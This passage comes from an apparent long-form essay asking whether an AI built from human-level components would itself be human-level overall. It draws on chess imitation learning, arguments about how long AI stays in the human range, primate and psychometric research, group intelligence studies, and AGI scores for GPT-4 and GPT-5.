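At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives the first network's rating as about 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. These two networks outperformed the best players they were trained on only at low temperatures, and the network trained on players rated up to 1500 never did.

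Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a network imitates $k$ players perfectly, its probability for move $y$ in position $x$ is the average of theirs:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

At a temperature of 1, the network's expected results are therefore also an average of the players' results, so they can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote. If each player finds the right move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of a dozen different blunders, a faithful imitator also finds it 40% of the time, but a network that always plays the most popular move finds it every time. This vote has the same weakness as the one in Condorcet's jury theorem, because if 60% of the players fall into the same trap, the network will fall into it every time.

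The paper proves that the vote can work even with a single teacher, if that teacher's mistakes are random, or with several teachers who are each good in different positions. In the games, the gain came mostly from a small number of positions. The network with teachers rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time at the lowest temperature and 23% at a temperature of 1. Its chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

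The third network's failure fits this explanation. In common positions, the games of players rated up to 1500 contained less variety than those of weaker players, so a vote had less random error to remove. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the paper suggests that a 1500 player probably fails to see things that a 2000 player sees, rather than just making random mistakes. The measure of variety covers only positions that came up more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle game, so this part of the explanation is less secure.

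So imitation doesn't limit a machine to the level of its best teacher, but the experiment doesn't show that a machine can exceed what its teachers collectively know. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of the networks finding solutions that a human expert could not. The gain is also hard to use in an argument about parts and wholes, because a component that has lost its random errors scores above 1. To raise $W$ without raising the component scores, the vote would have to improve the coordination instead. For example, a machine that had watched many shopkeepers might learn when to stop planning and check the shelf, a moment that each of them misjudges in a different way.

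The ceiling also applies only to training by imitation. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries things out and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so it doesn't need human examples to match. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, but the chess networks didn't. The paper also leaves out the further training that chatbots receive after learning to imitate text.

When a machine learns from scores instead of examples, the quality of the scoring limits how good it can get. A computer can check who won a game, whether a formal proof is valid or whether a program passes its tests, so a machine can in principle far surpass every person it learned from at these tasks. Nobody can score career advice as quickly or reliably. A builder who relies on reinforcement learning should therefore expect some components to exceed human level while others stay near it, and would have to limit the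 training to keep every component at human level.

How such training affects the connections between components depends on the tasks. Training on a thousand unrelated puzzles may produce a separate skill for each. If the builder instead scores the machine on its profits from running a simulated shop for months, the machine has to use sight, memory and planning together, and its score isn't capped at what the best human shopkeeper could earn.

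## Would landing at the human level be a coincidence?

A builder who copies the brain, or trains a machine on human examples, has some reason to expect a mind near the human level. Without a reason of that kind, Yudkowsky argues near the end of the 2002 paper, a machine would stay at the human level only by an unlikely piece of luck. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

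1. Humans are the first species on Earth clever enough to ask how clever a species can be.
2. The first species past a threshold is probably only a little way past it. Our level therefore tells us where the threshold is, and gives no sign that intelligence has to stop there.
3. Programmers don't design the way evolution does, and transistors aren't neurons. Even if evolution had reached a limit, a machine's limit would probably be somewhere else.
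4. A machine can improve in several ways, such as better code, more hardware or changes it makes to itself. To keep it at the human level, something would have to block all of them at exactly that point.
5. The human level is a small part of the range of possible levels.
6. So infrahuman and transhuman AI could each last a long time, and human-equivalent AI could not.

Yudkowsky never states the fifth premise, but the "exactly" in the fourth depends on it. The fourth premise uses an analogy from the game of Go, in which a player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group with one liberty left has not been captured. Similarly, a project that has run out of ideas for better code may still be able to buy a bigger computer. Yudkowsky called human equivalence a "chimera", meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

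### The first species past the line

The first two premises come from evolutionary psychology, where treating humanity as the summit of evolution was frowned upon. Researchers in that field said that our ancestors evolved to *some* point, and that the species that reached it later called itself humanity.

We should expect the first species to ask this question to be only a little past the threshold, because culture changes much faster than genes. Once a species can build up knowledge over generations, it gets from stone tools to scientific psychology in perhaps 50,000 years, which gives selection little time to change its brain. The human level need not be the limit for general intelligence, just as the width of the English Channel was not the limit for aeroplanes, even though the first one to cross it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

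This is a good answer to the suspicion that our level is a ceiling. If we would be near the threshold with or without a ceiling, then our being near it is not evidence for or against one. Yudkowsky grants that some bound might rule out anything much cleverer than a person, but finds it hard to believe that a bound on all possible minds would fall at the level of the first primate species able to do computer science. We also can't tell from this argument how far past the threshold we are. If brains were improving quickly at the time, our ancestors may have gone well past it before culture developed.

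### Staying at a level and starting there

According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Novag Super Constellation was the top machine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in 1984, with a rating of 1631. That is a little better than an average player. A machine from that year that still works still plays at about 1631, so it has been at the human level in chess for more than forty years.

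So premise 4 has to be about a machine that somebody keeps improving, or about the best machine in the world at any given time, not about a machine that everyone leaves alone. For the second of these, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall uses the word "diahuman" in *Kinds of Minds*. He calls AI diahuman while its abilities are crossing the human range, and says the word describes a phase of development and only by extension an individual machine. Like Arbital, he avoids the term "human-equivalent".

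Premise 4 doesn't apply when the machine is first assembled, because nobody has tried any of the routes upward yet and it doesn't matter whether they are blocked. Premise 3 still holds, since a new design on new hardware has no particular reason to match a person exactly, and so does premise 5. Together they imply that the machine will probably miss the human range *if* nothing connects its level to ours.

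Landing at the human level would not be a coincidence for this machine, because its builders matched every part to a person's. Similarly, a suit made to a man's measurements doesn't fit him by chance, though bad sewing can still ruin it. How often human-level parts produce a human-level mind depends on the architecture and the implementation level, which the coincidence argument doesn't address. The argument is a good reason not to expect the human level by default, but it gives little reason to think a machine with human-level parts will miss it.

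### How big is the target?

Suppose possible minds range over 100 units of ability and a new machine is equally likely to land anywhere. Its chance of landing in the human range is then the width of that range, $w$, divided by the whole length, $L$:

$$P = \frac{w}{L}$$

Landing in the human range would be a coincidence if the range were 2 units wide, which gives a 2% chance, but unremarkable if it were 30 units wide, which gives a 30% chance.

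Whether landing at the human level would be a coincidence depends on the units used to measure intelligence, and nobody knows what those units are. Suppose the whole system could score anywhere from 0.01 to 100, where an ordinary adult scores 1 and healthy adults range from 0.6 to 1.8. If equal differences are equally likely, the chance of landing in the human range is about 1.2%. If equal *ratios* are equally likely, it is about 12%. The blogger Scott Alexander had the same problem comparing real animals in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). One measure of brain size relative to body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. Alexander didn't know whether to compare these by ratio, which makes the step from mouse to chimpanzee bigger than the step from chimpanzee to person, or by difference, which makes it smaller.

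Measuring intelligence on a single scale may be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* sets out a "nonlinear" model of AI, on which an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad capacities. If a machine had ten unrelated abilities, each with a 30% chance of falling in the human range, all ten would fall there about six times in a million, so a human balance of abilities would be a coincidence. But the machine in this question is assumed to have that balance, which greatly weakens Yudkowsky's case against human equivalence.

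Builders also aim for the human level, comparing each part with a person's and stopping work on it once it is at least as good. To see how much this matters, suppose the results form a bell curve centred on the middle of the human range.

| Typical error (one standard deviation) | Chance of hitting a range 2 units wide | Chance of hitting a range 30 units wide |
|---|---|---|
| No aim, all levels equally likely | 2% | 30% |
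| 20 units | 4% | 55% |
| 5 units | 16% | 99.7% |
| 1 unit | 68% | Nearly 100% |

Even poor aim nearly doubles the chance. But aim can also be consistently off in one direction. If a new design tends to come out 10 units low, with a typical error of 5, it lands in the narrow range 2% of the time, no more often than with no aim, but still lands in the wide range 84% of the time.

Builders' goals for the whole mind concentrate the results further around the human level. A firm that wants a shopkeeper may stop paying for improvements once the machine can keep a shop. That helps explain why the first machine on sale might be roughly human-level, but the firm can only make that choice after the whole machine has first been assembled. Before then, builders can aim for the human level only by adjusting the parts and testing a few of them together, and nobody knows how far off the whole mind would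 be.

### Nearly identical brains

Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow because all human brains are so alike. In his view, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee. If so, Alexander writes, AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

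Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that the brains are alike but denies that the rest of the argument follows. She compares them to a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some do several hundred miles an hour and others can barely crawl. A man building his own car, which doesn't yet match the slowest of them, might wrongly conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour it will soon do hundreds. The slow car in the yard is a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, so it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Mending it takes an afternoon, but getting from his own car to a rocket car might take two centuries.

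People may differ in the same way, as better and worse copies of one design. Grace's reason for thinking so is that harmful mutations keep arriving. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose each child is born with $U$ new harmful mutations on average, and selection removes a fraction $s$ of the existing ones in each generation. The number $n$ that a person carries stops changing when losses equal arrivals:

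$$ns = U, \qquad n = \frac{U}{s}$$

If each child gains one new mutation and 1% of existing mutations are lost each generation, the average person carries 100. Chance alone would leave most people with between about 80 and 120. If some of these mutations impair thinking, people will always differ in intelligence. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard a brain is to design, so we can't infer that difficulty from the differences between people. Grace allows one exception, where the harm from a single mutation happens to track the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer person.

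Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon reach the level of a living one. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the most important thing, electrical activity. Grace agreed and said this was her point, since surface likeness hides differences that matter. The same commenter wondered whether computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. She replied that a broken copy is easy to fix only when somebody already has the good design, and the best AI at any given time is by definition the best design anyone has.

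I think Grace's reply defeats the inference that AI would cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. If small faults can make people differ this much in ability when they all share an architecture, a newly assembled machine with a sound design but careless wiring could start well below the human level.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range, measured by what people do, is wide compared with the space below it. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. All these people were already good enough to be in the field. AI Impacts adds that differences in learning,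 rather than in general ability, may explain much of this variation.

On the other side, a commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people. On scales where ratios are meaningful, including running, the best and worst often differed by a factor of only two or three.

The two findings can both be right if Wechsler's simple capacities multiply in a whole job. Someone who is 25% better than a colleague at each of ten steps that multiply together produces about nine times as much. The human range would then be narrow for components but wide for whole jobs, and the machine has to land in the wider range. But the same multiplication also spreads out the machines' performance, because small flaws at each of ten connections compound into a large loss.

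### How long machines took to cross

For a machine or a field that keeps improving, the time it spends in the human range is the width of the range divided by the rate of progress, $r$:

$$t = \frac{w}{r}$$

At one unit a year, a range 2 units wide takes two years to cross and one 30 units wide takes thirty. At ten units a year, the same crossings take about ten weeks and three years. The crossing time also affects whether any machine lands in the range. If a new machine appears every six months and the crossing takes a single day, as in Alexander's example, the chance that one lands in the range is about 1 in 180. If the crossing takes three years, about six land in it.

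Chess has some of the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at a rating of 800 and the highest rating any person has reached at 2882. Programs climbed from the first rating to the second between 1957 and 2006, gaining about 42 points a year. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 doesn't count as the end, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a graph with no stated source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950, which would make the crossing longer.

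Chess programs gained about 31 rating points a year until 1984, when the best was rated 1631, then 58 a year until 2006 and 47 a year over the next 14 years. So the human range was wide, as Grace would expect, but progress didn't slow as programs approached the best human players, which fits Yudkowsky's view that it has no special reason to slow at the human level. At a random date between 1957 and 2020, the best chess program had a 78% chance of being within the human range.

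Go also took decades, according to the dates in Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. So did draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, although the end of that crossing is a judgement call, because the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. For the strategy video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) dates the end of the crossing to AlphaStar's win over a strong professional, though he seems to have ranked only about 13th on his circuit.

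*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) tracks programs that look for a diabetic eye disease in photographs. The first, in 1996, caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's program matched specialists in 2016. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, but these results are twenty years apart, and they cover only the last part of the range, from just below expert level.

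| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Diabetic eye disease (near-expert to expert) | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The last row looks much closer to Yudkowsky's view. It comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which used a large collection of labelled photographs and allowed five guesses at what each one showed. Five untrained people got between 74% and 89% right, and a practised person got 94.9%. Programs took at least 14 years to match the untrained group, then passed the practised person three years later with 95.5%. Between 1998 and 2020, the best program was in the human range only about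 14% of the time.

One possible reason for the difference is that people are built for seeing and not for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator for her homework out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. A weak chess player may be using the brain similarly, and may play about as badly as anyone can. Nearly everyone sees well, so the range for seeing would be narrow. But Alexander noticed that driving doesn't fit this explanation. It also draws on what the brain is built for, yet in 2017 his impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

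The long crossings in the table probably overstate how long a crossing typically takes. A commenter on Slate Star Codex remarked that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Tasks where machines crossed the human range in a week, before anyone thought of timing them, are therefore missing from the table. Every crossing in the table also ended by 2018 and involved programs built for one kind of task, so the table is better evidence about components than about whole minds.

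Sudden jumps in the rate of progress could also shorten a crossing, but they seem to be rare. In an exchange under the 2015 essay, Grace said she was looking for cases in any field where at least 15 years' worth of progress came all at once, and knew of about five.

A wide human range doesn't guarantee a slow crossing, however. Alexander tries out a scale on which a chimpanzee scores 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a constant pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would pass the village idiot seven or eight years later and then need another 37 to reach Einstein. But evolution covered the same distance very quickly by its own standards. If the scale is right, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as the hydrogen bomb was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. Progress could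 then be fast enough to cross even a wide range quickly. Alexander admits that chess engines and self-driving cars hadn't behaved like this, since each improvement had taken a lot of work.

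## What do animals, people and human groups show?

People and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor only about six million years ago, and psychologists can test both species. If apes had components as good as ours, the difference between ape and human minds would have to come from how the components work together. Otherwise, the components themselves might explain it.

### Apes and toddlers

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes. One theory is that a larger brain does everything better, from remembering to planning, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. A rival theory, the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, is that people mainly evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that children use these to learn other mental skills.

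In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared the theories by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each subject spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. In many of them, an experimenter hid a reward and the subject had to work out where it was.

| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
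|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Keeping track of a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

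The tie on physical tasks and the wide gap on social ones fit the cultural hypothesis, but the size of the social gap depends heavily on one test. The social score is the average of three scales, one of which consists entirely of copying a solution, with only three trials per subject. Without that scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better at finding hidden rewards from noises and shapes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the human speciality may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

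Researchers also dispute whether the comparison was fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) likens research of this kind to old IQ comparisons between human groups, which ignored differences in upbringing, preparation and testing conditions. According to the University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths*, apes in such studies have typically lived in cages, many are orphans, and they are almost always much older than the children. The apes in the 2007 study lived in unusually rich surroundings for captive animals and did the same tasks as the children. But a human ran every test, and only the children had a parent in the room.

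Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live in human company. So a social score partly measures how well an animal fits in with humans. Social skill also can't fully explain human intelligence, since dogs can understand a pointing finger but never learn to talk.

Very different animals can get similar scores on these tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two animals have equal parts, and even weaker evidence that the parts connect in the same way.

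None of these studies measured what a whole mind can do. Neither a toddler nor a chimpanzee can run a shop, and the large difference between them appears only over the next twenty years. According to the cultural hypothesis, the child's skill at learning from others gives it access to a huge stock of knowledge, the term $K$ in the combining rule. If so, one weak component could hold back a whole mind by keeping it from acquiring knowledge, even if the weakness made little difference on any particular day.

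But the other components don't stay equal as the child grows up. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) conclude in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with about seven for human adults. That puts chimpanzees at the level of a child of four or five, and human working memory keeps growing until around puberty. Human adults therefore have better working memory than chimpanzees as well as better social skills. Both differences may contribute to the overall gap between human and chimpanzee minds, so comparing the two species can't isolate the effect of architecture.

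### A chimpanzee that remembers numerals

On one memory test, a chimpanzee seemed to do better than people. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then flashed five numerals in random positions and covered them with white squares, which the animal had to touch in the order of the hidden numerals. At the fastest setting, the numerals were visible for 210 milliseconds, about as long as one eye movement takes. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 tries.

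A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% of the trials right when he had 210 milliseconds to look, almost as many as when he had three times as long. Nine university students got much worse as the time got shorter, and they were right less than half the time at 210 milliseconds.

But the students had only 50 trials each, while Ayumu had 500 and had also practiced for a long time on an easier version. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who did better than Ayumu, as Collins recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*.

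People may still be worse than chimpanzees at longer lists. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online and recorded about 16,500 trials by some 170 players. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score. With nine, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, about 3%. Chimpanzees have reportedly recalled eight numerals correctly 80% of the time. The online game was easier in one respect, because its numerals always started at 1 and had no gaps. But half the players made no more than 24 attempts, so the results don't show what people could do with as much practice as Ayumu.

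Even if Ayumu's component is at least human-level, his mind as a whole is nowhere near human-level. This is unsurprising if his language and planning are far below ours, and we can infer little from it about a mind whose components *all* score 1. It does show that one very good component can't make up for the lack of many others.

Read and colleagues question whether the numeral test measures working memory at all. An animal might take in a scene at a glance and remember the image for a few seconds without being able to hold several ideas in mind and work on them. Their own figure of two items is also indirect, because Read first inferred it from differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts. Both results could still be right, in which case a chimpanzee could score 1 on the numeral test and far below 1 on the memory that planning needs.

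### Abilities that rise and fall together

The parts of a mind are easier to study within one species, where everyone's architecture is much the same. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone who reasons well with words is likely to be better than average with numbers. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

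The psychologist Charles Spearman explained it with a single general factor, *g*, which affects every test. In the simplest version, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda g + e_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_i$ covers everything peculiar to that test. If we measure all scores in standard deviations, any two tests correlate at $\lambda^2$. A $\lambda$ of 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.49.

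Godfrey Thomson proposed that there need be no general factor. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses a random 490 of them. Any two tests share about 240 processes, and if each process matters equally, the tests correlate at

$$\frac{240}{490} \approx 0.49.$$

This is the same correlation as before, but it comes from a mind with nothing general in it. On Thomson's view, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one attribute. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says such tests appear impossible to build. The digit test, for instance, probably draws on attention and familiarity with numbers as well as memory, which is another reason why two minds with the same score may work differently.

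A more recent proposal, *process overlap theory*, comes closer to a combining rule. It keeps Thomson's many processes but gives a special role to a few executive ones, such as updating what is in memory, suppressing a tempting response and switching between tasks. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes these as a bottleneck that limits performance on many different tests. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one executive process can't compensate for weakness in another, but processes within a specific field, such as language, can compensate for one another.

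Suppose a puzzle requires a person to update their memory, which they do correctly 90% of the time, and to resist an obvious wrong answer, which they do 50% of the time. If the two successes are independent, the person solves 45% of such puzzles, and perfect updating would raise that only to 50%. A gap in vocabulary is less serious, because the person may be able to guess a word's meaning from the grammar around it.

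If this theory is right, builders who match a person's executive processes have also matched much of what makes the other parts work together, which would make a roughly human-level mind more likely. But psychologists developed the theory to explain differences between people, and a machine may have bottlenecks that no person has, such as a slow connection between sight and planning.

The correlations don't give the combining rule, because they relate the parts to each other rather than to the whole. They also don't measure the level of ability. If everyone's score on every test doubled, the correlations would stay the same, so a very intelligent species and a much less intelligent one could have identical positive correlations between tests. The human data also all come from a single architecture.

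A factor that describes differences between people need not exist inside any one of them. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the usual interpretation of $g$ goes from a statistical pattern across people to a psychological cause within each person. By analogy, large houses tend to have large kitchens, bedrooms and gardens. We could extract a "general size factor" from this pattern, but it would not be a part of any house. The common cause might be the owner's money.

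Apes seem to show a different pattern from people. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* reports on 48 apes of four species that took six tasks in ten sessions over a year and a half. Scores on nonsocial tasks correlated with one another, but scores on social tasks correlated neither with each other nor with the nonsocial ones. In *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, a press report republished by Neuroscience News, Manuel Bohn, one of the researchers, says the clusters one would expect from a human perspective were missing. He also stresses that the sample was small and that nobody has designed tests specifically for ape minds. The result may reflect a different architecture or just poor tests.

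### Savants

A *savant* has one ability far above their general level, and often has a developmental disorder. Savants are consistent with the positive manifold, because moderate correlations allow many exceptions. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve. People two standard deviations above the mean in one ability are, on average, only one standard deviation above the mean in the other, and about one in eight of them is below the mean in it.

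The artist Stephen Wiltshire can draw complex, accurate cityscapes from memory, and his language developed late. Roberts and Quillinan suggest that he would probably do about as well as Ayumu on the numeral task, although they didn't test him. They also mention a woman known as Elizabeth, who had a similarly vivid visual memory and a good memory for speech, which suggests that such a visual memory need not come at the expense of language. Some people remember almost every day of their lives but have ordinary memory for pictures.

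So one component can be far above 1 without raising the others. Wiltshire's memory made him remarkable at work that depends on memory, as we would expect if a strong component helps most with tasks that depend least on the others. But savants don't have a 1 on every component, so we can't tell from these cases what that combination would produce.

### Groups of ordinary people

Human groups come closer to the question's assumption of human-level components. Each member is an ordinary adult and so scores 1. Researchers can also rearrange how members communicate in a way they can't rearrange the parts of a brain.

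In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a group version of $g$. In two studies, summarised in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, they gave a range of tasks to 192 groups of three to five people. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, the *c-factor*, accounted for about 43% of the variation in their results. The c-factor also predicted how groups did on a new task, with a correlation of 0.52 for checkers on a computer and 0.28 for architectural design.

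Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with the c-factor, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation between groups. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took roughly equal turns to speak. If that is right, a group's performance depends much more on how its members interact than on how clever they are. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a later study by some of the same researchers, found a similar factor both in groups that met in person and in those that communicated only by text.

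Other results are much less favourable. *High-performing teams* cites studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. The test of emotional sensitivity is also doubtful, because most people without a developmental condition may score near the top, making them hard to tell apart.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from eight samples totalling 857 groups. The c-factor correlated with performance on further tasks at 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups. Only five samples, with 366 groups, came from studies that took members' own intelligence into account, so in most of the others a high c-factor might simply have meant that the members were clever.

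The gap between 2% and 80% is too wide for us to use the c-factor to judge how much the arrangement of a group matters. Even a perfect measurement of the c-factor would compare groups only with other groups, not with their own members working alone. If every group did half as well as its best member would have done alone, researchers could still find a strong c-factor. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats research on "synergy", the gain from working together, as a separate line of work.

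A chess game gives a more direct comparison. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played White over the Internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team chose each move by plurality vote. The game lasted four months, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. He later said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

A player rated 1600, which is about average, would score less than one point in a thousand games against someone rated 2850, roughly Kasparov's level at the time, by the usual rating formula. Such a player would normally lose quickly and give him no trouble. The team therefore seems to have played far above its average member, though still below the best individual in the world. One game isn't enough to tell how far above average the team played, or whether it played better than its own strongest members, whose ideas the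 others could adopt.

Besides voting, players could consult one another, and they all could see the complete position and had about two days per move. A weak player who could never have found a good move might still recognise it once somebody explained it. If 50,000 people had voted in secret after a minute's thought, the shared mistakes that spoil a jury's verdict would probably have spoiled many of the moves.

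### When nobody sees the whole problem

Ought, a research organisation, tried the opposite arrangement, which it calls *factored cognition*. It asked whether a group can do complex mental work if each person has very little context. The researchers hoped to learn whether people could use this method to supervise AI systems, but these experiments involved only people, as *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* explains.

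Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a January 2020 experiment in which researchers wrote short arguments, some valid and some invalid, for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. The group could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones because arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible even in isolation.

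To see why it might manage only some, suppose an argument has five steps. Participants accept a good step 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and the group accepts an argument only if every step passes. It then accepts $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the sound arguments. If an unsound argument has one bad step, the group accepts $0.9^4 \times 0.2$, or 13%, of those. The group accepts sound arguments more often than unsound ones, but it still rejects 41% of the sound ones. Someone with no more ability than any of the participants would presumably do better by reading the review from start to finish.

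A mistake can also be invisible at every step. One step might use "dark" to mean badly lit and the next to mean gloomy. Each looks fine separately, and only someone who sees both can notice the change of meaning. This is the human equivalent of a shopkeeping machine whose planner receives only a summary of the shelf.

But some problems divide well. In a related experiment, people took turns working on mathematics problems. One participant recalls in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that a problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The participant also says the experience changed how they document their own projects, so that they can resume them faster. Relay work depends heavily on the skill of leaving good notes, which someone working alone without interruption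 hardly needs.

Ordinary people can do better together than most of them would alone when they see the same problem, can recognise a good idea and have time to discuss it. They can do worse than a single person when each sees only part of the problem and the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. The people have the same abilities in both cases, but the group is organised differently.

The size of these effects in groups is a poor guide to their size in a single mind. Members of a group exchange only a few words a second and have to put every thought into language first, while sight and memory in one head share far more information, far faster. Evidence from groups may therefore lead us to underestimate what ordinary faculties can do when they are well connected. On the other hand, each member of a group is a whole mind, who can ask what a strange message means, take over a job that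 someone else has botched, or refuse to continue. If a machine's planner fails, its memory can't step in and plan, so a badly connected mind might do worse than a badly organised committee. Each new member also adds another copy of every ability, including memory and planning, while the machine in the question may have only one of each.

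## What do current AI systems show?

Researchers can keep an AI model's inner workings fixed while changing its memories, tools and collaborators, which nobody can do with a brain. Any change in its performance then comes from the new arrangement. But to learn anything this way about a mind with human-level parts, we first have to know how good the model's own parts are.

### Marks out of ten

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how close two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, come to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Using human tests adapted for machines, they graded the models on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more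 than a century of mental testing. Each ability is worth ten points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip when few cities have direct flights | 0 | 7 |
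| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Summarising the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising a shape after someone rotates it | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Judging whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choosing the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
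| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten points is a higher standard than the 1 in the combining rule, since many ordinary adults can't do calculus. It is also the maximum score, so GPT-5 would still get ten for mathematics if it were far better than a mathematics teacher. The table therefore shows how far a model falls short of a person, but can't show by how much it exceeds one.

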